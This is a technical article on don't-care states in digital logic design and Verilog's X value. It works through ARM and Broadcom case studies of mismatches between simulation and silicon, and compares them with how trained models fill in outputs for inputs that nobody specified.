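# How Circuits and Trained Models Behave on Inputs Nobody Specified

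## Unspecified inputs in circuits and in trained models

A digital circuit turns one pattern of zeros and ones into another. Its designer works from a specification that fixes the output for the inputs that matter. Since at least the 1950s, designers have left the output open for inputs that seem not to matter. The finished circuit still produces zeros and ones for those inputs, and the design software chose whichever values made the circuit simpler. Similarly, a machine-learning model's training data give the right output for some inputs, and training fits a function to them that also gives an output for every other input. Usually nobody looks at these extra outputs, but they matter when an input that nobody planned for arrives.

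### A circuit that recognises the digit 9

Take a circuit that reads one decimal digit and must output 1 for a 9 and 0 for any other digit. The digit arrives as four bits, A, B, C and D, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that 9 is 1001. Four bits can form sixteen patterns, and the digits use ten of them. The other six would be the numbers 10 to 15, and they never occur as long as the wires really do carry decimal digits. A truth table lists every input pattern with its output:

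| Number | Bits ABCD | Required output | Output of the smallest circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0000 to 0111 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1001 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1010 | open | 0 |
| 11 | 1011 | open | 1 |
| 12 | 1100 | open | 0 |
| 13 | 1101 | open | 1 |
| 14 | 1110 | open | 0 |
| 15 | 1111 | open | 1 |

The last six rows are don't-cares, inputs for which the designer lets the design tool choose the output. The tool needs a function with an output for every row before it can build anything. *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (Mishchenko and Brayton, 2007) counts as correct any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each don't-care row and keeps the other rows as they are. Such a function is a completion. Six open rows with two possible values each give 2⁶ = 64 completions, all of which meet the specification equally well.

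Logic minimisation is the search for the smallest circuit that meets a specification, and it can set don't-cares to either value. If the tool sets all six open rows to 0, the circuit has to test all four bits: A and D must be 1, and B and C must be 0. If the tool sets row 11 to 1 instead, the circuit can ignore C for rows 9 and 11, because they differ only in C and both output 1. Setting rows 13 and 15 to 1 as well makes B irrelevant too, which leaves a single AND gate that outputs 1 when A and D are both 1. The circuit must still test A and D, because the pattern for 1 (0001) differs from the pattern for 9 only in A, the pattern for 8 (1000) differs from it only in D, and both rows require a 0. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) gives the general rule that eliminating n variables multiplies the number of rows a piece of logic covers by 2ⁿ. Here, eliminating two variables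 increases the coverage from one row to four.

The designer asked for a detector of nines, and testing two bits takes less logic than testing four. The resulting circuit outputs 1 for 11, 13 and 15 and 0 for 10, 12 and 14, though nobody chose those outputs. Students seem to confuse a don't-care with no output, since the slides for the University of Washington's *CSE370, Lecture 7* include a reminder that they are not the same.

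All About Circuits' *Don't Care Cells in the Karnaugh Map* has a more physical example, an exercise bicycle in a museum that lights up to five lamps as the rider pedals faster. The speed reaches the lamp logic as a three-bit code from 000 to 101. The codes 110 and 111 never occur because an upstream board limits the voltage. The top lamp should light only for 101, but with 110 and 111 treated as don't-cares, its logic can test just the first and last bits. The fourth lamp needs no gates, since the first bit alone can drive it. If the limiter failed, a very fast rider would see the top lamp go out at 110 and come back on at 111, while the fourth stayed lit.

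### From the hardware description to the chip

To design a whole processor, engineers write a description at register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog, rather than filling in truth tables by hand. The description specifies how the values in the circuit's storage elements change from one clock tick to the next, and engineers simulate it. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of gates and connections. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting a hardware design's quality from its source code, lists the later steps. Engineers use other tools to place the gates, supply power and clock signals, and route the wires. They then verify the layout against design and manufacturing rules and send the design out for fabrication, a step called tape-out.

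Before that point they also run equivalence checking, which formally compares two versions of a design, such as the RTL and the netlist, over all input combinations. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course in which students take a chip through the whole sequence. The students also build a prototype on reprogrammable hardware, and learn from it that a chip may still not work after its subsystems have passed simulation.

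Designers introduce don't-cares at the RTL stage, writing them as X in Verilog. The University of Cambridge's *Don't care states in HDL* gives the example of a small arithmetic unit that adds, inverts or subtracts, depending on the case. For all other cases, the designer assigns 32 bits of X, which become "fuel to the logic minimiser". Simulators treat the same X as "unknown", and this double meaning is why ARM's two-input circuit passed simulation but could fail in silicon.

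Writing from experience as a verification engineer at the chip designer ARM, Turpin (2003) explains in *The Dangers of Living with an X* that synthesis resolves every don't-care during minimisation. The resulting netlist contains none, so an engineer studying the AND gate in the digit circuit cannot tell that an output of 1 was specified for 9 but not for 11. A new version of the synthesis tool may minimise the logic differently, and Turpin warns that this can expose a bug that had been dormant.

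Engineers accept this because circuits with fewer gates take up less area, which makes every chip cheaper. A signal that passes through fewer gates in a row also arrives sooner, which allows a faster clock, and less switching uses less power. The savings from don't-cares vary widely. In *External Don't Cares in Logic Synthesis*, Lee, Riener and De Micheli (2023) took ten circuits with twelve inputs and three outputs that their optimisation method could not shrink further, and randomly declared 248 of the 4,096 input patterns don't-cares. One circuit lost 89 of its 319 gates (28%), while another lost none. When they also allowed the tool to ignore one of the outputs whenever another was 0, the savings ranged from under 1% to 31%. Because the don't-cares were random, these figures are weak evidence of what a commercial design would gain. Turpin thought the trade was generally a poor one, because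 verification already takes up 70% of the work and an undetected bug can force the company to remake the chip.

### Why an output may be open

It is reasonable to leave an output unspecified if the input cannot occur, or if nothing uses the output when it does. An output may also be unspecified because nobody thought about the input, which is not a good reason.

O'Reilly's *Incomplete Logic Functions* gives the usual textbook example of an input that cannot occur, a pair of interlocked switches that cannot both be closed, so the pattern 11 never reaches the circuit. Impossible inputs also arise inside a circuit. If one wire carries "x and y" and its neighbour carries "x or y", a gate that reads both never receives a 1 on the first wire and a 0 on the second. Software can prove such an input unreachable by analysing the gates.

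Lee and colleagues point out that a tool cannot derive external don't-cares from the circuit alone, so somebody who knows the surrounding system has to supply them. The reliability of the label "unreachable" then depends on how well that person knows the system. The label was correct for the museum bicycle because of a voltage limiter on a different board. In circuits with memory, random values at power-up or a bit flipped by radiation can also produce a state that no sequence of legal inputs would.

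When an output goes unused, the input does arrive, perhaps constantly, and the circuit produces an arbitrary value, which is harmless as long as nothing reads it. Lee and colleagues give the example of outputs that feed a chain of prioritised conditions, where the lower-priority outputs make no difference once a high-priority one is 1. But Mishchenko and Brayton warn that using the don't-cares of several gates independently can produce wrong results at the circuit's outputs. For example, a signal may reach an OR gate along two separate wires. A tool may replace either wire with a constant 0, because the other still carries the signal, but replacing both loses the signal.

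Cases that nobody thought about are harder to spot, because they look the same in the code as cases the designer has ruled out. In the Cambridge arithmetic unit, the final X covers every situation outside the three named cases. A reader can't tell from the X whether the designer proved that no such situation exists or simply stopped listing cases. Turpin wants designers to ask of every X, "is it really a don't-care?"

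A designer can also specify the outputs for invalid inputs. The Texas Instruments SN7442A decoder reads a four-bit digit and switches on one of ten output lines. It keeps all ten lines off for the six invalid codes, so the two-bit test is not enough for its line for 9. The company's SN7447A, which drives numeral displays, produces special symbols for inputs above 9, so a person looking at the display can tell that the input is not a digit.

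### The same ten rows as training data

When the ten specified rows go to a learning procedure instead of a logic minimiser, each row becomes a training example consisting of four bits and the right answer. The training distribution describes which inputs occur in the source of the examples, and how often. Here it consists of the ten digits, so the codes 10 to 15 are off-distribution inputs, which means they are of a kind that the training data did not cover. An input can be new to the learner without being off-distribution. If the training set had left out the digit 4 by accident, a 4 would still be an ordinary input with an obvious right answer.

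*Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* makes the connection to circuits explicit by calling the missing rows "holes or don't cares". It notes that a circuit built from the remaining rows comes with a guarantee for those rows only, and hypothesises that the right kind of logic optimisation will fill the holes accurately. This differs from the circuit designer's attitude, because "accurately" implies that the values in the missing rows matter. *Neural Combinatorial Logic Circuit Synthesis from Input-Output Examples* (2022) describes a way to learn circuits from lists of examples, and suggests that neural methods may be the natural choice when such synthesis needs inductive assumptions about how to go beyond the examples.

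A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that one hidden layer of 2ⁿ⁻¹ units is enough to express every true-or-false function of n bits. For four bits, eight units can express all 65,536 functions, including the 64 completions of the digit table. All 64 fit the training data perfectly, so the data cannot determine which one the network learns.

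The usual explanation for what a trained model does on unspecified inputs is simplicity bias, the tendency of a learning method to produce simpler functions among those that fit its data. The term means little without a stated measure of simplicity, and even for this small table, different measures rank the functions differently.

- Counting gates gives the AND of A and D. The count depends on which gates are available, though. Checking whether an odd number of four bits are 1 takes three gates if the designer may use XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and far more with only AND, OR and NOT. *Boolformer* (2023), a paper on a neural network that writes logical formulas, excludes XOR, and odd-or-even functions turned out to be the hardest for the network to learn.
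- A learner that receives the digit as a single number x, instead of four bits, could use one threshold and output 1 whenever x is above 8.5. That fits all ten digits and gives a 1 for all six open codes.
- For polynomials in x, simple usually means low degree. The lowest-degree polynomial through the ten points is x(x−1)(x−2)…(x−8)/9!, of degree 9. It equals 0 for the digits 0 to 8 and 1 for 9, then 10 at x = 10 and 5,005 at x = 15. In the four bits, by contrast, the lowest-degree polynomial that stays at 0 or 1 everywhere is A times D, which is the AND gate again.
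- The 2019 paper on networks has its measure in the title. A function has low entropy when it gives the same output for nearly all inputs. By that standard the best completion sets all six open rows to 0, with a single 1 in sixteen rows against four for the AND gate.

Only experiments can show which of these measures, if any, describes what trained networks do. The most direct evidence comes from neural networks completing a truth table.

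### The comparison as a hypothesis

The hypothesis to test is that training sets outputs for inputs outside its data much as logic minimisation sets them for don't-cares, as a by-product of a preference for simple functions. If so, the outputs on uncovered inputs should follow a pattern that this preference predicts, just as the outputs for 11, 13 and 15 follow from ignoring B and C. Tests on covered inputs should pass regardless of the outputs on uncovered inputs, so a new version of the minimisation tool or a fresh training run could change those outputs without changing any test result. Specifying an answer for an input should also remove the problem for that input, as it did in the Texas Instruments decoder.

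The comparison is imperfect. A truth table has one output per row, and a logic minimiser must match it. Training data, however, contain mistakes and sometimes give different answers for the same input, in which case no function agrees with all of them and there is strictly no completion. Learners may also trade some accuracy for simplicity. The function that always outputs 0 is right on nine of the ten digits, so a learner that tolerates one error in ten could return it. An equivalence check would reject a synthesis tool's netlist for the same mistake.

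Circuits and trained models also differ in how many inputs are left open. Six open rows are easy to list, but a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ values, about 10²³⁶. Nobody can list the images that a training set leaves open, and it is often unclear which inputs count as covered. If a model accepts whatever its users send, it is usually impossible to prove that an input will never occur. Most open outputs in trained models are probably open because nobody thought about them.

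A logic minimiser has an explicit cost to reduce, such as the number of gates. Ordinary training reduces the error on the examples, so a preference for simple functions has to come from somewhere else: the form of the network, the starting weights, the way the steps proceed, or a penalty on large weights. Two runs from different starting weights can fill in the unspecified inputs differently. Logic tools can also miss the smallest circuit. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, one circuit of 456 gates lost 83 when the tool could use only don't-care inputs, but only 35 when it could use don't-care outputs too. Extra freedom can never make the smallest possible circuit larger, so the second run must have stopped well short of it.

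## ARM's two-input circuit that passed simulation and could fail in silicon

A circuit with two inputs has only four input patterns, so an engineer can quickly simulate them all. Turpin uses such a circuit to show that a design can pass a complete simulation and still behave differently once built. This happens because the symbol X has two meanings.

### One symbol, two meanings

A Verilog signal can be 0, 1, X or Z, where Z means that nothing drives the wire. The language's designers intended X to mean "unknown" in simulation, according to Stanion (2000), *Circuit synthesis verification method and apparatus*, a patent belonging to the design-software company Synopsys. Many synthesis systems later treated X as a don't-care.

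No standard now reconciles the two meanings of X. The current Verilog standard defines only how code simulates, as Lööw (2025) notes in *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog*, and the older standard for synthesis was withdrawn and never replaced. The synthesis standard gave X both meanings in a single sentence, which Lööw (2022) quotes in *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development*. Lööw adds that when simulation and synthesis give code different meanings, commercial synthesis tools sometimes stop, sometimes print a warning and sometimes silently build a circuit that differs from the simulated one.

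Many Xs in a simulation come from sources other than don't-cares. Sutherland's *I'm Still In Love With My X!* lists eleven sources of Xs, including storage elements that haven't been reset, unconnected inputs, and two outputs driving the same wire to opposite values. The simulator applies the same fixed rules to every X. For example, 0 AND X gives 0, because the result would be 0 whether X were 0 or 1, and NOT X gives X.

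In hardware, "a AND NOT a" is always 0. Under these rules, if a is X, the simulator computes X AND X and returns X, because it has no record that the two Xs are opposites. Turpin calls this X-pessimism. Engineers lose time chasing unknowns that no real circuit would produce, but X-pessimism rarely hides a fault.

X-optimism can hide a difference between simulation and silicon. When the condition of an "if" statement is X, a Verilog simulator always takes the "else" branch, but the real signal will be 0 or 1, so the hardware could take either branch. Turpin's first example is a counter that advances only when an enable signal is 1. If the enable signal is X, the simulated counter doesn't advance. If the synthesis tool has turned that X into a 1, the counter on the chip does.

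Sutherland gives another example, a program counter that can either load a new address or add one to the current one. A processor design uses this counter but never needs to load an address, so its designer leaves the load input unconnected. In simulation, the unknown input leads to the "else" branch, which adds one, as the designer wanted. In silicon, the unconnected input may settle at the value that means "load", and the counter then loads an arbitrary address at every clock tick.

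Sutherland still considers some optimism useful, including 0 AND X = 0. Many circuits reset a storage element by ANDing its input with a reset signal of 0. If the simulator returned X for that AND, the simulated design could never leave its unknown starting state, even though the real one would reset.

### A complete test of four input patterns

Turpin's circuit has inputs i1 and i2 and outputs o1 and o2. When i1 is 1, o1 copies i2. When i1 is 0, the designer assigns X to o1 to mark it as a don't-care. If o1 is 1, o2 is 0; otherwise, o2 copies i2.

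The single X in the code covers two input patterns, 00 and 01, and the synthesis tool may fill them independently. That gives four completions. Each cell below shows o1 and then o2:

| i1 i2 | RTL simulation | Circuit 1: o1 = i1 AND i2 | Circuit 2: o1 = i2 | Circuit 3: o1 = 1 if i1 equals i2 | Circuit 4: o1 = (NOT i1) OR i2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | X, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | X, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
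| 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Does o2 ever reach 1? | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

A toggle test checks that an output can reach both 0 and 1. In a simulation of all four input patterns, o2 passes because it is 1 for the pattern 01. But it is 1 only because o1 is X, which makes the simulator take the "else" branch. In hardware, o2 can be 1 only if i2 is 1 and o1 is 0. This never happens when i1 is 1, because o1 then copies i2. That leaves only the pattern 01, for which the synthesis tool chooses the value of o1. Circuits 1 and 3 set it to 0, so o2 works as simulated, but circuits 2 and 4 set it to 1, which leaves o2 stuck at 0 for every input.

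According to Turpin, Synopsys's synthesis tool produces Circuit 2. The other three circuits each need a gate to compute o1, whereas Circuit 2 passes i2 straight through and ignores i1. Its second output is a constant, which needs no logic either, so the search for the smallest circuit leads directly to the fault.

The mistake was to call o1 a don't-care. The input i1 = 0 occurs, and o2 uses the value of o1 when it does, so neither of the good reasons for leaving an output open applied. The synthesis tool worked correctly, since Circuit 2 agrees with everything the designer specified. More simulation could not have revealed the mistake, because every input pattern had already been simulated. Turpin concludes that a passing simulation, even an exhaustive one, is no evidence that a don't-care is harmless.

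Coverage reports, which list the branches of the code that tests have exercised, can mislead for the same reason. In another of Turpin's examples, a signal w1 is X whenever the input is 0, and w2 is NOT w1. The code has one branch for w1 = 1, another for w2 = 1 and a final "else". On a chip, w1 or w2 must be 1, so the final branch can never run. In simulation, both are X and only the final branch runs. The report therefore marks the impossible branch as tested and the other two as untested.

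Simulating the netlist instead of the RTL would expose the stuck output, because synthesis has by then replaced the designer's Xs with zeros and ones. But netlist simulation is much slower, and Turpin says the industry had largely given it up in favour of equivalence checking.

### Why the equivalence check passes

An equivalence checker compares a reference design, here the RTL, with an implementation, here the netlist. If the reference contains an X, the checker needs a rule for what counts as a match.

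By default, most checkers let an X in the reference match either value in the implementation, a mode Turpin calls 2-state consistency. This rule is simple to apply to o1, where the X is written in the code, but for o2 the checker has to work out how far the X's effects reach. Stanion's patent describes one way to do this, by computing the lowest and highest values each signal could take. For the pattern 01, o1 and o2 could each range from 0 to 1. The netlist's constant 0 is within that range, so the check passes.

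For this pattern, the simulator gave o2 the value 1, while the checker allows either 0 or 1. Both follow their own rules correctly. A pass in the checker's default mode confirms that the netlist is a valid completion, but not that it will behave as the simulation did.

The stricter mode, 2-state equality, replaces each X in the reference with an extra input that the checker can set to 0 or 1. For the pattern 01, setting the X to 0 gives o1 = 0 and o2 = 1 in the RTL, but the netlist gives o1 = 1 and o2 = 0, so the checker reports both outputs as different. It also reports o1 as different for the pattern 00, where setting the X to 1 contradicts the netlist's 0. The user guide for Synopsys's checker, Formality, advised against using this mode for netlists, saying that they contain no don't-cares. Turpin calls that advice incorrect for any design whose don't-cares are reachable.

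The strict mode also reports harmless don't-cares, because a netlist has one fixed value for each input pattern and the checker can always try the opposite value for the X. In the circuit that recognises the digit 9, it would report all six codes from 10 to 15, even though those codes never arrive. The checker compares the logic between one set of storage elements and the next, so it has no information about which patterns can occur when the system runs. Turpin recommends starting with the strict mode. If a design fails it but passes the default mode, engineers may accept the result once they have proved that every X behind the failures is unreachable.

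A third setting, which treats Xs on both sides as don't-cares, is worse than either. It was the default in Conformal, a checker then sold by Verplex. When engineers compare two versions of the RTL, this setting lets a fixed 0 in the old version match an X in the new one, which synthesis may later turn into a 1. ARM first noticed the problem when comparing Verilog code with its translation into VHDL, another hardware language.

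Even the strict mode misses some differences once a register has stored an X. Turpin's example uses casex, a Verilog statement that compares a value with a list of patterns and lets an X match anything. An eight-bit register holds two ones followed by six Xs. In simulation, it always matches one of the listed patterns, 11001100, which gives an output of 1. On a chip, each of the six bits is 0 or 1, and only one of their 64 possible settings matches that pattern, while the other 63 give an output of 0. The strict mode reports that the six stored bits may differ, but it passes the output because it treats the register's contents as a new input of zeros and ones. An engineer who sees a matching output could easily dismiss the differences in the register. Turpin wants designers to stop using casex.

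To catch such cases, a tool has to follow values through the registers from one clock tick to the next, which is called sequential equivalence checking. A later paper by Turpin, announced on EDACafe, uses this method to uncover hidden Xs. *Comparing your design to itself*, on Tech Design Forums, recommends using it to compare a design with itself. The comparison is useful because two identical copies given identical inputs can disagree only if something undetermined, such as an X, took different values in them.

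Default settings still favour the lenient rule. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, the documentation of the open-source checker EQY, states that an X output in the reference counts as equal to any value in the implementation. Unlike Verilog, EQY gives X when an "if" has an unknown condition and its two branches disagree. Under that rule, o2 would be X for the pattern 01, so nobody could record it as having reached 1. The documentation warns engineers to verify the reference under EQY's treatment of X if they expect the netlist to inherit its properties. An ordinary Verilog simulation doesn't guarantee that the netlist will inherit them.

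### Correct parts in an incorrect whole

The stuck output appeared where one piece of logic used the open output of another. In a large design this happens across the boundaries between parts, which different engineers may write and synthesise at different times. The engineers rely on being able to replace a part's specification with any correct version of the part. Brand, Bergamaschi and Stok, three IBM researchers, call this replaceability in *Be careful with don't cares* (1995). It holds automatically when there are no don't-cares, because a correct part then computes exactly the specified function. With don't-cares, a correct part may compute a different function. Whether it is safe to insert depends on what "don't-care" and "correct" mean, and the researchers worked out conditions for three meanings.

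Their later paper, *Don't cares in synthesis* (Brand, Bergamaschi and Stok, 1998), showed the stronger result that the design languages of the time could not combine unrestricted use of values such as X, implementation of a large design one part at a time, and assurance that the final circuit is correct.

Cutting Turpin's circuit in two at o1 gives a small example of the conflict, though it is not their proof. A part, or the whole circuit, counts as correct if it matches its specification wherever simulating that specification gives a 0 or a 1. The first part computes o1, and a plain wire from i2 is a correct version of it because the wire gives the right value in both rows where i1 is 1. The second part computes o2 from o1 and i2. Its specification contains no don't-care, so its gates reproduce it exactly. Joined together, the two correct parts output o2 = 0 for the pattern 01. Simulating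 the specification of the whole circuit gives 1 there, so the whole is incorrect.

Loosening the definition so that o2 is also open for this pattern would make the whole circuit correct again, but the engineers' simulations would no longer predict what the chip will do. Synthesising the two parts as one would not solve the problem by itself, because Turpin's tool had the whole circuit and still used the wire. Doing so would at least let a checker detect that the open value of o1 affects o2.

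Stanion describes the same difficulty in the checking tools. Their makers had assumed that only the specification contained don't-cares, that these could be listed for the outputs of a block, and that engineers could check each block in isolation. In practice, designers write Xs in the middle of a block, and two versions of the RTL may contain different ones. Synthesis may also optimise one block, merge it with its surroundings and optimise again. The final netlist can then be a valid implementation even though no block in it corresponds to a block in the specification. To confirm that the netlist is valid, a checker has to carry the don't-cares from inside the original block to the design's outputs.

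### An illegal bus size

A designer can create don't-cares without writing an X, by promising the synthesis tool that certain inputs never occur. Turpin reports such a fault in logic that set HSize, a two-bit signal for the size of a bus transfer. Four select lines determined its value. Line 0 selected the value 10, line 3 selected 01, and lines 1 and 2 selected the values of other signals. The designer used special comments in the code to tell the synthesis tool that no two lines would be active at once.

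The simulator ignores comments. It checks the lines in order and stops at the first active one, so with lines 0 and 3 both active it sets HSize to 10. The synthesis tool relied on the comment's promise that only one line would be active at a time, and left out the logic that gives earlier lines priority. Its circuit ANDs each value with its select line and ORs the results, which is smaller and works as long as the promise holds. With lines 0 and 3 both active, it merges 10 and 01 into 11, but the rules of ARM's AHB bus required HSize to be below 11.

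An engineer can set up an equivalence checker to assume the same promise holds, and it will then pass the netlist. ARM found the fault through formal property checking, in which a tool searches all possible sequences of inputs for one that breaks a stated rule. The rule was that HSize stays below 11, and the check failed before the design shipped.

Turpin simplified the paper's examples from real problems at ARM, but none of them describes a failed chip. ARM began investigating the interaction between don't-cares and X-optimism as a theoretical possibility, when none of its netlists had shown the problem. The two-input circuit proves that a fault can get past exhaustive simulation and a default equivalence check, but the paper has no data on how often this happens. Zhao, Yan and Feng, engineers at the chip company Broadcom, later wrote in *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related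 RTL Bugs* that poor understanding of how simulators treat X had led to many faults in finished chips.

### Treating a don't-care as a "don't-know"

Turpin mainly recommends treating every don't-care as a "don't-know" until somebody has proved it unreachable. Of the three benefits in the 1998 result, ARM chose to restrict X and keep the other two.

Much of the proving can be automated. ARM used a property checker called Solidify, which checks, for each branch of the RTL, whether any sequence of zeros and ones can reach it. If none can reach a branch that assigns X, the X is safe. Turpin wants designers to keep such Xs, because they allow smaller logic and cannot cause a difference between simulation and silicon. Unlike an equivalence checker, Solidify follows values through registers, which is often necessary to show that a state never arises.

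Some reachable don't-cares are also harmless, but showing this takes more work. Turpin describes a controller that does not use its counter while idle. The controller does reach the idle state, where the counter's next value is X. The X is harmless if the counter never stores it, so the engineer has to prove that the counter's enable signal is 0 whenever the controller is idle. The proof also requires that the controller's own state is never X. If it were, the test for "idle" would not succeed in the simulator's logic, and the property would pass without being checked.

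Designers should assign fixed values to the remaining reachable don't-cares, either by hand or by running a logic minimiser on the RTL and putting the resulting equations back into the code before verification begins. The minimiser still picks values that give small logic, but simulation now tests the function that ARM will manufacture. If the designer of the two-input circuit had written o1 = i2 in the RTL, simulation would have shown o2 stuck at 0 and the toggle test would have failed.

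Turpin also suggests a crude check for existing designs: simulating them once with every X set to 1 and once with every X set to 0. On the two-input circuit, the run with ones gives Circuit 4 and exposes the stuck output, while the run with zeros gives Circuit 1 and passes. In a larger design, the Xs can be filled in many more ways than these two runs cover. Some newer simulators instead follow both values of an X through the code.

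Designers also assign X in states that should never arise, hoping that the unknown value will spread to an output where a test will detect it. But X-optimism can turn the X into an ordinary 0 or 1 on the way. Turpin recommends using an assertion instead, a statement in the code that stops the simulation and reports an error where something forbidden happens. For the bus-size logic, the assertion would check that exactly one select line is active. ARM also proposed two standard assertions for Xs themselves. One reports an X on a signal while other logic is reading it, such as on a data bus during a read. The other reports a signal that changes from a known value to X. Engineers who add such checks everywhere in an existing design can expect a large number of errors, 99.9% of them false by Turpin's estimate.

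A few coding rules reduce the risk further. Turpin prefers Verilog's conditional operator to "if" statements because it returns X when the condition is unknown and the two possible results differ. Zhao and colleagues object that long chains of conditions are very hard to read in this form. Turpin also wants every "case" statement to end with a default line that assigns X. This is consistent with the rest of the advice as long as the lines above it cover every reachable combination of zeros and ones, because the default line then runs only when an X arrives from elsewhere, and passes it on where an engineer can see it.

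Replacing don't-cares with fixed values doesn't always make the circuit larger. One of Turpin's examples passes on one of three data inputs, depending on which of three select lines is active, and treats the output as a don't-care unless exactly one line is active. The smallest circuit checks line 0 to decide whether to pass on input 0. Synopsys's tool instead checked that lines 1 and 2 were both off, which gives the same result when exactly one line is active but needs extra gates. When the designer specified an output of 0 for the case where all three lines are off, the tool sometimes found the smaller circuit. Synopsys corrected this behaviour in one of its two Verilog compilers in 2003.

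ARM applied the method to the ARM1136 processor core. Its engineers removed over 5,500 Xs by minimising the logic in advance, and the automatic search for unreachable code then took under two hours instead of a weekend. Removing Xs speeds up formal tools because they have to consider both values of every X. Turpin does not report how the core's area changed, or how many of the 5,500 Xs had been hiding a fault.

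## The Broadcom audio chip that hung on its last channel

ARM caught its bus-size fault before the design shipped. Broadcom was less lucky with an in-house audio-processing block that it already considered proven in silicon. The block handled 16 channels of audio data. For a new chip, Broadcom made a few small changes, including an extra channel for debugging.

Zhao and colleagues explain that small changes under a tight schedule usually get a "delta" test plan, in which engineers rerun the old tests and add some for whatever is new. The team extended its 16-channel tests to 17 channels, and every RTL simulation passed before tape-out. Months into testing the finished chip, the engineers found that the system hung whenever it used channel 16, which is the seventeenth and last channel because the numbering starts at 0.

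### An index one past the end

The block keeps one request bit for each channel in an array with entries 0 to 16. A signal named "channel" selects one of these bits for a state machine, a circuit that moves between named states, in this case three. When a request arrives, the machine moves from idle to select and then to grant. It stays in grant while the selected bit is 1 and returns to idle when the bit is 0.

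Because of a coding error, "channel" was sometimes 17, for which the array has no entry. A Verilog simulator returns X in this case, where many programming languages would stop with an error. The X became the condition of an "if" statement, so the simulator took the "else" branch and sent the machine back to idle. A grant normally ends this way, so the tests passed. On the chip, the selection logic had to return 0 or 1, and a 1 would keep the machine in the grant state.

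Zhao and colleagues don't report what the netlist returned for entry 17, but minimisation could have produced the hang. An index that reaches 17 needs at least five bits, and five bits can hold 32 values. Only 0 to 16 are legal, so the minimiser can choose any outputs for 17 to 31. Since 16 is the only legal value whose top bit is 1, the smallest selection logic can pick entry 16 whenever the top bit is 1 and ignore the other four bits, much as the detector of nines ignored B and C. Index 17 would then return channel 16's own request bit, and the machine would stay in grant for as long as channel 16 kept requesting. Broadcom's tool may have chosen different outputs.

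After many failed attempts to explain the hang, the engineers ran the channel 16 test on the netlist of the whole chip, and the simulation failed the same way the silicon had. Synthesis had turned the "if" statement into gates, so the simulator's rule about taking the "else" branch no longer applied. It had also turned the array read into ordinary logic with an output for every index.

Engineers rarely run a full test suite in netlist simulation. It is slow, and it suffers from X-pessimism, which means it reports some signals as unknown when their values are actually determined. Someone has to find these signals and force them to known values by hand. Zhao and colleagues consider this impractical for any chip of reasonable size.

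### Disabling the channel

A hardware repair would have meant paying for a new version of the chip. Broadcom weighed that cost against the severity of the fault and disabled channel 16 in software instead. This made an index of 17 unreachable, though the chip's response to that index is unchanged.

The engineers confirmed this with a formal tool as well as simulation. They described the software's behaviour to the tool as a set of constraints, and it proved that no X could then reach any of the signals it was checking, including those that had failed before. The proof holds only while the software behaves as described, so the fault would return if a later version turned the channel back on.

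### Simulating both values of an X

The team then tried methods that might have caught the fault before manufacture. The first was Xprop, a mode of Synopsys's VCS simulator. When a condition is X, the simulator works out both branches and merges the results.

VCS offers two ways of merging, which Baddam and Sukhija, in *Challenges of VHDL X-propagation Simulations*, compare with ordinary simulation and with silicon. The table covers an "if" statement whose condition is X:

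| Result if the condition is 1 | Result if the condition is 0 | Ordinary simulation | Silicon | Realistic merge | Pessimistic merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | X | X |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | X | X |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | X |

In the audio block, one branch led to grant and the other to idle, so the merged next state contained an X. The X spread until the test bench's existing checks detected it, and the channel 16 tests failed. Broadcom could have found the fault with the tests it already had. They had been producing the index of 17 all along and had passed only because of how the simulator treated X.

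Baddam and Sukhija also had to decide what an array read should return when the index is unknown. If the number of entries is a power of two, every index is valid, and the simulator can merge all the entries. With 17 entries, the index might be past the end, so their simulator returns X even if all 17 agree.

The method runs 6 to 24 times faster than simulating a netlist, according to an estimate by Joyce quoted in Narain (2018), *Prakash leaks SimFix X-pessimism tool replying to Dan Joyce GLS*. It also works on code that the engineers wrote and can read. *Ad-hoc translations to close verilog semantics gap* (2008) achieved a similar effect by automatically rewriting the Verilog source, and reported useful results on two industrial designs.

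But Wood (2022), an engineer at the chip company Graphcore, warns in *Enter the Terrifying World of Simulation / Synthesis Logic Mismatches* that the language standards don't define these modes and that the modes differ between simulators. Wood found that the modes catch about 95% of X-optimism bugs and recommends netlist simulation for the rest.

Merging can also produce an X where a chip would have a known value. Baddam and Sukhija give the example of a register with the rule "if a is 1, set a to 0". On a chip, a is 0 after the next clock tick whatever it was before. The simulator merges the new 0 with the old X and gets X at every tick. The engineers had to rewrite the condition as "if a is not 0". When such an X locks up a whole test, finding its source can take a long time. The engineers compared the signals that were X at the end of the failed run with the same signals in an ordinary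 run of the test, then worked through those that differed.

Most exposure to X-optimism is probably harmless, because an unknown value on a bus does no damage while nothing reads the bus. In *X-Propagation Woes*, Piper and Vimjam counted the exposures in an open-source controller for I2C, a simple serial bus. Over 344,108 clock ticks, the controller's data output was exposed 38,490 times, and four bits of its command register were exposed twice. Piper and Vimjam suspected the register when a more accurate simulation revealed an error that the ordinary one had hidden, in which the bus returned an acknowledgement instead of the refusal the test required. They work for Real Intent, which sells tools for this problem, and chose the example to demonstrate one of them.

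### Tracing an X with formal tools

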